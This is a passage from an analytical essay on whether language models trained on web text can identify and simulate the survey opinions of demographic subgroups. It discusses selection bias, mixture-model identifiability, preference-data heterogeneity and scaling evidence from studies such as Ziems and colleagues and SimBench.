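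The condition also looks less likely to hold where few people are online. In India, Yang and colleagues found that the same Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. After weighting, women made up 34% of its sample but 48% of Indian adults, and rural people made up 25% of the sample but 69% of adults. However, selection does not distort every topic. Price (2019), in *New Data From Pew Research on Adult Users of Twitter*, quotes Pew's finding that on some subjects Twitter users' views were not dramatically different from those of all US adults.

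### Outsiders write much of the text about a group

A corpus can contain a lot of text about a group but little by its members. Suppose outsiders write nearly all the text that mentions a group by name, and describe its members as traditional. The text would be the same whether 80% of the members hold the traditional view or only half do and outsiders keep repeating the group's old reputation.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether models portray groups as outsiders imagine them. Across their studies, they recruited 3,200 participants from 16 American identity groups, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers then prompted four models to answer as a member of each group, collected 100 responses per question, and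 used six similarity measures to test whether the responses were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per group for a question about what it is like to have that identity in American society. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, the count was 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

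The result for White people hints at the cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that does mention it tends to come from others. If so, the label in the prompt makes the model draw on text about the group instead of text written by its members.

They tried to avoid this problem by replacing the label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", since names accompany online text more often than group labels do. For Black men and women, this often brought the responses closer to the members' own accounts, though a gap remained and there were exceptions, including Black men on Llama-2. It helped less for White men and women. Using names also doesn't help with groups that names don't reveal, such as people with impaired vision.

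Their other remedy was to raise the temperature, because the models' responses were also too uniform. In 100 responses, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. Higher temperatures made GPT-4's responses more varied, but by 1.4 it was producing nonsense, and even then its responses matched human variety only on a crude count of distinct word sequences.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues later tested prompts on five newer open models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). Using names and an interview format in the prompts reduced stereotyping across 15 combinations of race and gender. For the eight combinations that the survey data covered, it also brought the models' answers to 100 Pew survey questions closer to those of real respondents.

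These remedies are as much evidence against the premise as for it. A name in the prompt adds no new survey data about Black Americans. If it brings a model's answers closer to what Black Americans say about themselves, the model had already learned something of their own accounts, and that part of the gap was elicitation error. The rest of the gap could be any kind of error. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2023 on models that had all been trained further after pre-training, so the results can't isolate the effect of what the text lacks. They base their claim that newer models will have the same trouble on an argument about how such models learn, and they limit it to models trained in the usual way on online text.

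Outsiders can also be right about a group. If a group's reputation follows its opinions, even with a delay, the two worlds in the example eventually produce different text.

### What people publish and what they tell an interviewer

Suppose, finally, that every member of a subgroup writes and identifies themselves, and that 80% of them post in favour of a policy. They might all give an interviewer the answer they had posted, or a quarter of the supporters might say they are unsure, in which case a survey would find 60% in favour. The text is the same in both cases, so even under these generous conditions it does not identify the estimand, which is the distribution of survey answers.

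Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, studied respondents to a large US survey who had volunteered their Twitter names. They took 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines by 1,129 of these people, judged the writer's stance from each tweet, and compared it with the writer's survey answers.

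In the survey, 44% of respondents were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, but the readers almost never confidently recognised a neutral author from a tweet. Excluding neutral answers, about 30% of the people whose tweets looked favourable to vaccines or masks had given the opposite answer in the survey. This share would be lower among ordinary users, because Joseph and colleagues deliberately sampled supporters, opponents and undecided people in similar numbers, although only about 15% of respondents opposed either measure.

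Some of these people had changed their minds, since many of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, months after the survey. But that can't explain all of the disagreement, because two survey answers from one person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet did, regardless of the time between them. Where the survey and tweets disagreed, the tweets consistently leaned liberal, which was also the dominant view on Twitter.

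Surveys can also discourage candor. Reinhart and Tibshirani raise the possibility that some people were embarrassed to tell a survey they were unvaccinated, and an anonymous forum may well be franker than an interview. But even if the forum is closer to people's real views, a model can't use it to predict survey answers without information on how the two differ. That information comes from people observed in both settings, as in Joseph and colleagues' sample.

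*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that simulated answers on sensitive subjects often diverge from survey data because they favour the socially acceptable reply. It also notes that later training meant to make models less biased may suppress biases that real respondents have. The divergence is weak evidence about the corpus, since that training could have caused it.

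### Polls and ethnographies inside the corpus

A more general reply addresses all four premises at once. Besides posts and articles by self-selected writers, the corpus contains published polls, tables that break their results down by group (cross-tabulations), and ethnographies, in which a researcher lives among a group and describes it. A pollster records each respondent's age and sex, seeks out people who never write, and uses a survey to question the group's members directly. Two worlds with identical forum posts but different subgroup opinions will therefore still differ in their poll reports.

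This reply seems to me to succeed when pollsters have already asked the question and reported the group's answers. The remaining problem is estimation, as with any rarely stated fact, and scale should help with it. But the published figure may be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Bradley and colleagues also criticised surveys whose estimates had been published.

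Researchers usually test models on well-known surveys, whose results are the most likely to be in the corpus. A larger model may do better on such a test by remembering more published tables, so its improvement is weak evidence that it can predict answers to questions nobody has asked. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) therefore has models predict people's answers to items the models have not seen, and compares their predictions with those of conventional statistical learning methods trained on survey data. It notes that most studies of silicon sampling leave out that comparison.

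All the published polls of a group, taken together, can be consistent with different answers to a new question, though they do narrow the possibilities. Someone who knows how a group feels about taxes and hospitals can make a decent guess about a new hospital tax, and an ethnography may help by explaining why people hold their views. But such a guess depends on how opinions go together within the same people, and published tables mostly report one question at a time. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* found that models reproduce these relationships poorly. Under its main settings, every model it tested matched the range of real respondents less well than a baseline that drew each answer independently of the others. We would expect this pattern from models that had learned from tables, although poor elicitation could also produce it.

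Narrow intersections of groups are a problem even for old questions. Suppose a poll reports that 60% of women, 40% of men, 60% of rural people and 40% of city people favour a policy. Suppose also that the four combinations of sex and place are equally common. Both columns below fit the published results.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural women | 70% | 50% |
| City women | 50% | 70% |
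| Rural men | 50% | 70% |
| City men | 30% | 10% |

The full identified set for rural women runs from 40% to 100%. World 1 is the natural guess because the effects of sex and place add up in it. A model that assumed this would often do well, but it would fail for groups where the effects don't add up, and the published tables don't show which groups those are. Pollsters have a good reason not to publish finer tables, because the samples would be small. If rural women over 60 are 3% of the population, a poll of 1,000 people includes only about 30 of them.

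A corpus also leaves out what happens after its end date, and two worlds can agree up to that date and diverge afterwards. How much this matters depends on the subject. Views on the importance of family probably change slowly. By contrast, the official count that Yang and colleagues used shows the share of Indian adults with a first vaccine dose rising from 15% to 60% between mid-May and mid-September 2021, so a perfectly accurate table from May would have been 45 percentage points too low four months later.

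Whether a corpus identifies the answers of the Bangladeshi women in Ziems and colleagues' prompt can depend on the form in which it includes the survey data. The question about family is an old one, and a report of how Bangladeshis as a whole answered it would be enough to identify the national figure. But the prompt adds six more attributes, and an ordinary published table is unlikely to combine them all, so a corpus that included only the tables would leave a range of possible figures for these women. The World Values Survey also releases its individual records, and a corpus that included those in readable form would contain the women's answers, up to sampling noise.

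## When hidden groups can be recovered from unlabelled text

A corpus with no survey records or published table for a subgroup may still contain unlabelled posts by its members. Statisticians have worked out when hidden groups can be recovered from such data, and their conditions indicate how much a model could learn about the subgroup from ordinary text.

The usual tool is a mixture model. Every author belongs to one of m groups, and nobody has recorded which. Write πₖ for the share of authors in group k, and μₖ(x) for the probability that an author from group k makes statement x. If an author's statements are independent draws from the group's distribution, the probability that one author makes the statements x₁, …, xₙ is

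P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ πₖ · μₖ(x₁) · μₖ(x₂) · … · μₖ(xₙ),

summed over the groups. In words, chance assigns the author to a group, and the group's distribution then generates everything the author writes. The groups are identified if only one set of sizes and distributions could have produced P.

### Two statements by the same author

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and every statement either favours or opposes a policy. In one population, 90% of one group's statements are favourable and 10% of the other's. In another, the figures are 60% and 40%. If each author contributes one statement, half of all statements are favourable in both populations, so the two corpora are statistically identical however many authors they contain.

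Now let each author make two statements, and keep track of which statements come from the same person. The share of authors who make two favourable statements is

- ½ (0.90² + 0.10²) = 41% in the 90/10 population,
- ½ (0.60² + 0.40²) = 26% in the 60/40 population.

Two statements by the same author agree 82% of the time in the 90/10 population and 52% of the time in the 60/40 population. With two statements each, about a dozen authors are enough to make that difference twice its standard error. The difference cannot be detected from one statement per author, even with a million authors.

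The pairs also give the groups' exact figures. If the overall favourable share is a and each group lies a distance d from it, the share of authors with two favourable statements is a² + d². In the 90/10 population, d² is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, so the groups lie 40 points either side of 50%. Wang finds a similar boundary for topic models, in which each document mixes several hidden topics. A researcher who sees one word per document can learn only the average of the topics, but seeing two narrows the topics to finitely many possibilities, provided the researcher already knows how often documents mix them in each proportion.

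All of this assumes that an author's statements are independent draws from their group's distribution of opinion. Suppose instead that people have fixed opinions, and that 90% and 10% are the shares of people in the two groups who favour the policy. An author's two statements then always agree. Half of all authors make two favourable statements in both the 90/10 and the 60/40 populations, so the second statement doesn't help tell the populations apart. Real opinions on a single policy are probably closer to fixed than to independent draws, so the extra statements that help are mostly those about other topics.

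### Unknown group sizes

When the two groups are known to be equal in size, the only unknowns are the favourable shares in each group. If the group sizes are also unknown, there is a third unknown, but pairs of statements supply only two numbers. These can't determine all three unknowns, as the populations below show.

| Share of authors whose statements are all favourable | Two equal groups, at 60% and 40% | 80% of authors at 55%, 20% of authors at 30% |
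|---|---|---|
| One statement | 50% | 50% |
| Two statements | 26% | 26% |
| Three statements | 14% | 13.85% |

A third statement settles the matter. Call the three shares m₁, m₂ and m₃, and let a and b now be the favourable shares in the two groups. Both a and b satisfy

x² = (a + b)x − ab.

Averaging this equation over authors gives m₂ = (a + b)m₁ − ab. Multiplying it by x before averaging gives m₃ = (a + b)m₂ − ab·m₁. Solving these two equations gives a + b and ab, which determine a and b. The group sizes then follow from m₁. If m₃ is 14%, a + b is 1 and ab is 0.24, so the groups are at 60% and 40%. If m₃ is 13.85%, a + b is 0.85 and ab is 0.165, so the groups are at 55% and 30%.

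Two quite different accounts of the population therefore differ by 0.15 percentage points in m₃. The groups are identified, but so weakly that even a test using every pattern of answers needs about 28,000 authors, with three statements each, for the difference between these populations to reach twice its standard error.

### More groups and richer statements

Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, extend the argument to any number of groups, m. They assume that the researcher knows which statements share an author and that each author's statements are independent draws from one group's distribution, but they assume nothing about the distributions themselves. With 2m − 1 statements per author, no other set of m or fewer groups can produce the same data. With 2m − 2, some sets of m groups produce the same data as another set of m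 or fewer. Ruling out sets of more than m groups as well takes 2m statements per author.

Ten groups could thus require 19 statements per author. This worst case arises with a single yes-or-no question, because the groups can then differ only in their proportions of "yes" and "no". Text is richer, so fewer statements can be enough. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three per author are enough for any number of groups if no group's distribution is a weighted combination of the others (that is, if the distributions are linearly independent). Two are enough if each group also makes some statement that no other group ever makes. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) covers intermediate cases. For example, if every set of five among the ten groups is linearly independent, five statements per author are enough to exclude every rival mixture of ten or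 fewer groups.

The statements need not all be of the same kind. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, study several different measurements of each person. For an author, these might be a view on a policy, a mention of grandchildren and a regional spelling. The measurements must be independent within each group, so that among older people, say, those who mention grandchildren are no more likely to favour the policy. For m groups and yes-or-no measurements, it is enough to have

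2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Two groups need three measurements, ten groups need nine, and a thousand groups need only 21. If each measurement has four possible values, five are enough for ten groups.

This result seems encouraging for extracting subgroups from text, but it has two important qualifications. Allman and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the number of groups, and they prove identification only generically, which means for all parameter values outside an exceptional set of zero volume. For instance, if two groups answer identically on everything, the data determine their combined size but not the size of each. Exact ties are rare, but groups that are nearly alike are close to this exception and therefore hard to separate.

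Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe an example by Goodman with three groups and four yes-or-no measurements. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent frequencies, but infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data because the distributions the model can produce have only 13 dimensions. By the formula above, adding a fifth measurement removes this problem in all but the exceptional cases.

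Researchers often rely on anchor words in topic models, which are words that occur in one topic and no other. The equivalent here would be a phrase that only one group uses. If only members of the 90% group used it, and used it regardless of their view of the policy, 90% of its users would favour the policy, and researchers could estimate the group's opinion directly from those users. The method is sensitive to exceptions. If one in five users of the phrase came from the 10% group, the figure would drop to 74%.

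Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, point out that a topic model is almost always unidentified without some constraint. The anchor-word condition easily fails because real topics tend to share keywords. They prove that a weaker condition is enough. Roughly, the documents must spread widely over the possible blends of topics, and the researcher must choose the most compact set of topics that fits them. The documents can't settle that choice, since looser sets of topics fit them equally well.

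### The naming problem

None of these results establishes which recovered group is which. Older and younger people could swap places in the 90/10 population without changing the corpus. The identified set for older people's support therefore contains both 10% and 90%, and collecting more statements does not eliminate either value.

Allman and colleagues call this label swapping and consider it harmless for most statistical work. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) considers a predictor trained at one hospital and used at another where hidden patient groups occur in different proportions. The method recovers the groups in an unknown order, which is harmless because the prediction sums over all of them. In survey simulation the order matters, because the estimand is the opinion of a named group.

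The groups that a mixture model recovers may also have little to do with age. The model divides authors in whatever way makes an author's statements independent of each other, and that division may be closer to party than to any census category. Suppose the 90% and 10% clusters are two political camps, and a share c of older people belongs to the 90% camp. Older people's support is then 0.90c + 0.10(1 − c). If the corpus contains no information about c, and older people are at most half of the population, their support could be anything from 10% to 90%, even if the model recovered both camps perfectly.

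Outside knowledge can show which recovered group is which. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem by Hu and Schennach in which three sets of measurements fully identify a latent variable. One of its conditions is that some known feature of a measurement, such as its average, equals the latent variable. Without that condition, the measurements determine the variable only up to an unknown relabelling of its values.

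Labels on part of the text can do the same job. Suppose some authors state their age, and among them older people mention grandchildren in 30% of posts and younger people in 5%. In a forum where nobody gives an age, 10% of posts mention grandchildren. If the two rates carry over, older people write a fifth of the forum's posts, since 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.10, and they write 60% of the posts that mention grandchildren. Suppose also that 48% of all posts favour a policy, and 64% of the posts that mention grandchildren do. Writing o and y for the favourable shares among older and younger people's posts,

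0.20·o + 0.80·y = 0.48 and 0.60·o + 0.40·y = 0.64.

Solving the equations gives 80% for older people and 40% for younger people, even though no post in the forum is labelled. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the same kind of equations to work out group shares at the second hospital when only the first has recorded the groups.

The calculation assumes that within each age group, people who mention grandchildren have the same views as people who don't. It also assumes that each age group mentions grandchildren at the same rate in the forum as among the labelled authors. If the forum's younger users mention grandchildren in 2% of posts instead of 5%, the same forum data imply 68% support among older people, not 80%, and the unlabelled posts would not reveal the mistake.

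Similar reasoning applies to traits that vary continuously. Suppose age and religiosity both shape what people write, and that in suitable units they are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference, rescaled, are then also independent and follow that curve. A model that describes people by the sum and difference can therefore fit the text exactly as well as one that uses age and religiosity. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves a general form of this result. Without assumptions about the traits or how they shape the data, infinitely many other sets of traits, each mixing the true ones, produce the same data.

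*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2020) avoids the problem by using an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the period a text comes from. Suppose some posts come from a retirement forum, where age varies much less than elsewhere but religiosity varies as usual. In that forum, the sum and the difference of the two traits are correlated. Age and religiosity are the only pair that is independent in both places, so the symmetry disappears. Zheng and colleagues study a more general setting, in which their theorem requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of the auxiliary variable for n traits, or five kinds of source for two traits.

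### Exact failure with little ambiguity

Allman and colleagues obtain their results by fixing the number of groups in advance. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, ask what happens without that restriction. In their model, a person with traits z answers "yes" to item j with probability

P(Xⱼ = 1 | z) = f(βⱼ + αⱼ·z).

Here f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, βⱼ sets how popular the item is, and αⱼ sets how strongly each trait affects the answer. Answers are independent given the traits. The traits can have almost any distribution across the population, including several clusters of any size.

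The first result is that exact identification fails for almost every set of item parameters. A change in the distribution of traits can cancel any sufficiently small change in the parameters, leaving the distribution of answers exactly as it was. Fixing the traits' average, their spread and any finite number of similar summaries does not prevent this. In mixture terms, identification that generically succeeds with a fixed number of groups almost always fails when that number is left open.

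Their second result is that the ambiguity is tiny when each person answers many items. With p items, two sets of parameters that produce the same data can differ by at most

C · exp(−c (log p)²),

where C and c are constants. This shrinks faster than any power of p. In a simulation with one trait and six items, Cui and Xu could stretch the items' sensitivity to the trait by only about one part in 10³⁴ before the distribution of answers had to change. With three traits the ambiguity was larger, but it also fell as they added items.

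The result holds only if the number of traits is specified, each trait affects enough of the items, and extreme trait values are rare. Uncertainty about how the traits are distributed shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of items, p, so a hundred times as many items cuts it to a tenth. That slower rate may be the relevant one for someone who wants to know how many people hold which views. A trait with only weak effects can also be absorbed into the distribution of the other traits without changing the data, and such a trait might be what distinguishes a small subgroup.

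These findings show that classifying an error as estimation error or identification failure does not determine how large it is. The ambiguity in Cui and Xu's model is identification failure by definition, since no number of additional people removes it, but for six items and one trait it is far too small to matter. In the mixture where 28,000 authors are needed to separate two populations, identification is exact but accuracy is poor. When a corpus fails to identify a subgroup's opinion, whether a model must get that opinion badly wrong therefore depends on the width of the identified set.

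The 90/10 and 60/40 populations remain indistinguishable even with ten times as many authors if each contributes only one post, because this only adds more of the same kind of data. Having ten linked posts per author provides a new kind of data that can distinguish the two populations, at least if each post adds new information.

The naming problem does not shrink in the same way. Cui and Xu's bound allows the traits to be rotated, as in the example of age and religiosity, and adding items does not determine the rotation. If older people's support could be anywhere from 10% to 90% because nothing links the clusters to age, that range does not narrow even when each cluster's opinions are known very precisely.

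### Two-way and three-way comparisons

The same mathematics applies to the data that developers use to train models on human preferences, which typically pool many raters' choices between two replies. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether such data can be used to learn how preferences differ between people. They assume that each person's rating of a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary from person to person.

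Hidden groups cannot be recovered when each person gives only one two-way comparison. The proof uses a population in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair of replies then splits the population 50:50, whatever the weights are. For example, a population split evenly between people who prefer formal replies and people who prefer informal ones produces the same data as a population in which nobody cares about formality.

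One choice among three replies per person is enough to recover the groups, given infinitely many people and sufficiently varied replies. Suppose a neutral reply is added to the formal and informal ones, and someone who likes formal replies prefers formal to neutral 88% of the time. Under the standard choice model, that person picks the formal reply 87% of the time when offered all three, the neutral one 12% and the informal one 2%. In the divided population, the neutral reply therefore gets 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each, whereas each would get a third if nobody had a preference.

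Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (*Learning Correlated Reward Models*, 2026) reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which the values a person places on different options follow a joint normal distribution. They want to learn which preferences go together, for example whether people who like one option also tend to like another. For any such population with three or more options, infinitely many other populations would produce the same two-way comparisons. Data on which of three options people like best identifies the average values and the correlations, up to an arbitrary choice of scale and zero point.

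A choice among three works because it gives two linked comparisons: the same person prefers the winner to each of the other two. Asking the same person twice also gives linked data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that lasting differences between people can be measured by subtracting how often one person disagrees with themselves from how often two different people disagree. In the 90/10 population, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time, a gap of 32 points. In the 60/40 population, the gap is 2 points. This method also assumes that the repeated answers are independent given the person's underlying preference, so a rater who remembers the first answer would inflate the gap.

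Saravanan and colleagues point out that when raters must choose, an even split can also mean that everyone would have preferred not to answer. Repeating the question does not reveal this, but letting raters abstain does.

Two-way comparisons can reveal hidden groups if there are enough of them and each is linked to the user who made it. With such data, the algorithm in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) sorts users into types and estimates the preferences of almost all of them. The difficulty comes from pooling single, anonymous choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that such pooled data do not reveal even the average value users place on a reply.

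### What web text supplies

Web text plausibly provides several linked statements for many authors. A long post, a blog or a forum thread with usernames contains far more than the three measurements needed to recover two groups. But these links are often lost, because a corpus usually stores each page as a separate document, and a person's comments on different sites appear to come from different people. Someone who leaves one short comment contributes little more than one statement, so the groups that can be recovered are those whose members write at length.

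Large groups also plausibly differ in enough ways to satisfy the linear independence conditions. Vocabulary, spelling and subject matter provide thousands of measurements, and researchers have had some success in predicting age, gender and party from writing style. Narrow groups are less likely to satisfy the conditions. Rural women in their early sixties probably write much like rural women in their late fifties, so they are close to the exceptional case where only the combined size of two groups can be identified.

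Independence within groups almost certainly fails. Among older people, views on taxes, immigration and vaccines are correlated, and sentences in one post share a subject and a mood. A researcher can reduce the dependence by splitting older people into conservatives and liberals, then splitting those groups again. But the researcher then has more clusters to name and no longer knows the number of groups in advance, although Allman and colleagues' theorem requires that number. Cui and Xu's model allows for more varied populations but still requires independence given all the relevant traits.

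Anchor phrases exist only approximately. "As a 67-year-old farmer" comes close, but it also appears in quotations, fiction and jokes. Such phrases are more useful as labels, and the web contains a great many of them for large groups. It is much more doubtful whether the labelled authors resemble the unlabelled ones.

These conditions favour groups whose members write a lot and often say who they are, such as supporters of the main American parties. For the rural Bangladeshi women with a primary education, there may be few linked statements and fewer labels. Even with plenty of both, a mixture model would recover only the views of the women who write. Estimating the views of the rest would require another source of information.

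## How fidelity changes as models grow

The conditions for recovering hidden groups describe what a model could learn from a corpus. Researchers test what models learn in practice by comparing the simulated answers of small and large models with survey results. That comparison is hard to interpret when the larger models were also trained on different text, so the most useful evidence comes from models trained on the same corpus.

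### Eighty-five models trained on one corpus

For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 85 models on each of three corpora and released them all. Ziems and colleagues tested the 85 trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. These models share one design and have from 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters. Their training compute ranges from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

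A given amount of compute can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees more. Held and colleagues therefore trained several combinations at each of seven compute levels. Ziems and colleagues take the best combination at each level and fit the line

log L = α + β · log C,

where L is the error, C is the compute, and β is negative if error falls as compute grows. Although the suite contains 85 models, the line thus rests on about seven points.

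For opinions, L is the average KL divergence between the survey's response distributions and the model's. The fit has an r² of 0.85, so compute accounts for 85% of the variation in error. The r² was 0.97 for people's choices in psychology experiments and 0.88 for a forecasting task, in which the model sees a person's earlier answers in a long-running US study and predicts their answers in the 2019 round. Error on opinions fell with compute in every region Ziems and colleagues tested.

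Like the Bangladeshi women, the members of each group in this test share seven attributes. Requiring at least 30 respondents per group limits the test to combinations of attributes that are common in the survey. It also limits the test to 17 countries and territories, which do not include the United States or any member of the European Union. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare subgroups, which are the ones people most want to simulate.

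Even so, this is good evidence for the scale side of the argument. Models with bigger budgets had more parameters and trained on more DCLM text, but not on any new kind of text, so some of the small models' error must have been the kind that shrinks with scale. That holds even for Myanmar, which English web pages cover thinly. Its fit has an r² of 0.9, tighter than the fit for all regions together, which would be hard to explain if such text contained nothing useful about people in Myanmar.

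It is less clear that all of the improvement came from reduced estimation error, or that it concerned the groups themselves. Very small models may handle the question format badly, in which case part of their error is elicitation error. Held and colleagues found that format matters a great deal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scale explained 28% of the variation in error when they scored only the answer letters, and 61% when they scored each letter together with the option's text, the method Ziems and colleagues adopted.

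A model can also improve on all 17 regions by learning what survey answers look like in general. Hardly anyone anywhere says that family is "not at all important", and a model that learns this will give answers closer to those of the Bangladeshi women without learning anything specific to them. Measuring how much of the gain comes from such general patterns requires a comparison with the population-average baseline, which gives every subgroup the answers of the whole population.

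### Speed of improvement and strength of correlation

The 85 models are small by current standards, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters. The lowest average KL divergence that any of these models reached in each region ranged from 0.23 for India, the best result, to 0.48 for Myanmar, the worst.

For example, if a group splits evenly on a two-option question, a model with a KL divergence of 0.23 would put the split at about 80 to 20, and a model with 0.48 would put it at about 89 to 11. Ziems and colleagues describe the distortion as significant.

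To see how well general ability predicts these errors, they then combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single score and correlated it with the model's error in each region. The r² was 0.60 for Canada, 0.080 for Myanmar and 0.064 for Pakistan.

To explain the differences, they counted how often the names of each region's largest cities occur in a sample of a billion tokens from DCLM. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Indian cities 12,601 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and cities in Myanmar 761 times. The logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.7 with the regional r², and the rank correlation was 0.8.

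That correlation is suggestive but uncertain. Ziems and colleagues list counts for only eight regions, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.7 runs from about 0 to 0.94. City names are also a rough measure of coverage. Libya's cities appear more often than South Korea's, perhaps partly because some mentions of Tripoli refer to the city in Lebanon. A news report about Karachi may also contain little about what people there think.

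Ziems and colleagues conclude from these results that simulations of opinions in underrepresented populations improve more slowly with scale. They advise researchers who study places like Canada and China to start investing in simulation, and they expect Pakistan and Myanmar to be left behind. But a low r² shows that models with similar benchmark scores differ widely in their error, not that simulation improves slowly.

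An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that in region A, a rise of one standard deviation in general ability lowers the error by 0.05, and that models scatter around this trend by 0.04. The r² is

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.61.

In region B, the same rise lowers the error by 0.10, but individual models scatter around that trend by 0.34, so r² is 0.08. The error falls twice as fast in region B as in region A, but r² is about an eighth as high.

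Scatter of this kind could easily arise among the 35 models because their developers trained them on different text. The models include two multilingual families, XGLM and BLOOM. A model trained on more Burmese or Urdu than the others might do well on Myanmar or Pakistan but poorly on English tests, which would weaken the correlation without slowing improvement.

Ziems and colleagues name Myanmar as a region that the current approach to scaling will serve badly, based on the low r². But they also use it to illustrate how quickly compute could remove the error, based on the compute curve's slope of −0.25.

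A direct comparison of slopes would better support the pessimistic claim. Ziems and colleagues state that the tasks least related to general ability, including Pakistan and Myanmar, have the weakest slopes across the 35 models. Those slopes measure how much error falls as benchmark scores rise. Because developers aim for high benchmark scores, the slopes are relevant to whether the models they are likely to build next will help these regions. The slopes do not measure how much error falls when compute grows and the corpus stays the same, which would require comparing the regional slopes across the 85 models.

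Held and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a different task. They divide the error on one population's data by the error on a reference population's and fit

G(C) = γ · C^Δβ,

where γ reflects the initial gap and Δβ the difference in the rates of improvement. If Δβ is negative, the gap closes as compute grows, and if it is positive, the gap widens. The method separates a population that starts behind from one that falls further behind.

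On samples of written English from different countries, some gaps with US English narrowed as models grew, some widened and some stayed the same. Models improved faster on the English of countries with more English speakers online. The correlation was 0.82 for the models trained on DCLM and similar for those trained on the other two corpora.

This is the best evidence that thinly represented populations gain less from scale, and it comes from the same models that Ziems and colleagues used. But it concerns how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the gaps from US English were only a few percent. A model could learn to write like Sri Lankans without learning what Sri Lankans think about a policy, or the reverse. Some gaps also shrink with scale. On MMLU, the DCLM models' shortfall in the humanities relative to science subjects fell from 21% to 12% over the same hundredfold range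 of compute.

### Behavioural tasks that stayed flat

In the work of Ziems and colleagues, the clearest failures of scale come from experiments on behaviour. They used Psych-101, a collection of transcripts in which people make repeated choices, such as picking one of four buttons that each give a different number of points. The model predicts a person's next choice from their choices so far.

Error fell with compute in most of the experiments, but in six the slope was not statistically significant, and in one it was zero. In that experiment, by Schulz and colleagues, the options' payoffs are related, so people can use what they learn about one option to guess the value of another.

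A flat curve might only mean that small models can't yet learn a task from the prompt. To test this, Ziems and colleagues further trained models from two families, at sizes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and tested them on participants who were not in the training data. They chose five experiments with weak scaling and, as a check, two with strong scaling.

The largest models significantly outperformed the smallest on the two check experiments, so there was enough training data to reveal an effect of size. They did so on only one of the five weak experiments, which relates people's choices to how strongly they prefer money now over money later. Performance stayed flat on the other four, which involve related payoffs, risky gambles, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and carrying lessons from one task to another.

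These four are not cases of identification failure, because the further training gave the models thousands of human transcripts from the same collection, the kind of new data that helps when web text does not determine the answer. Ziems and colleagues suggest that people use shortcuts in these tasks that the models do not reproduce.

A flat curve may also mean that small models have already learned everything predictable in the task. The error here measures how well a model predicts one person's next choice, and part of that choice may be unpredictable. If people pick between two buttons more or less at random, no model can do better than a small one that assigns each button a probability of 0.5. Opinion error is less affected by this problem because its target is the group's distribution, not a single person's answer.

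### Size and named groups in SimBench

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests a wider range of models on a wider range of questions. It includes 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and its data come from participants in more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 questions about whole populations. Another has 6,343 test cases, taken from five large surveys, about groups with one named attribute.

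The score compares a model with a uniform guess:

S = 100 · (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the uniform one. This formula misbehaves when people are almost evenly divided. If 52% of people say yes and a model predicts 60%, the model is off by 8 points and the uniform guess by only 2, which gives a score of −300. In the later version of their paper, published in 2026, Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset. If that average is 25 points, the same prediction scores 68. The headline scores are identical in both versions, so the change appears to clarify the method and not to alter the results.

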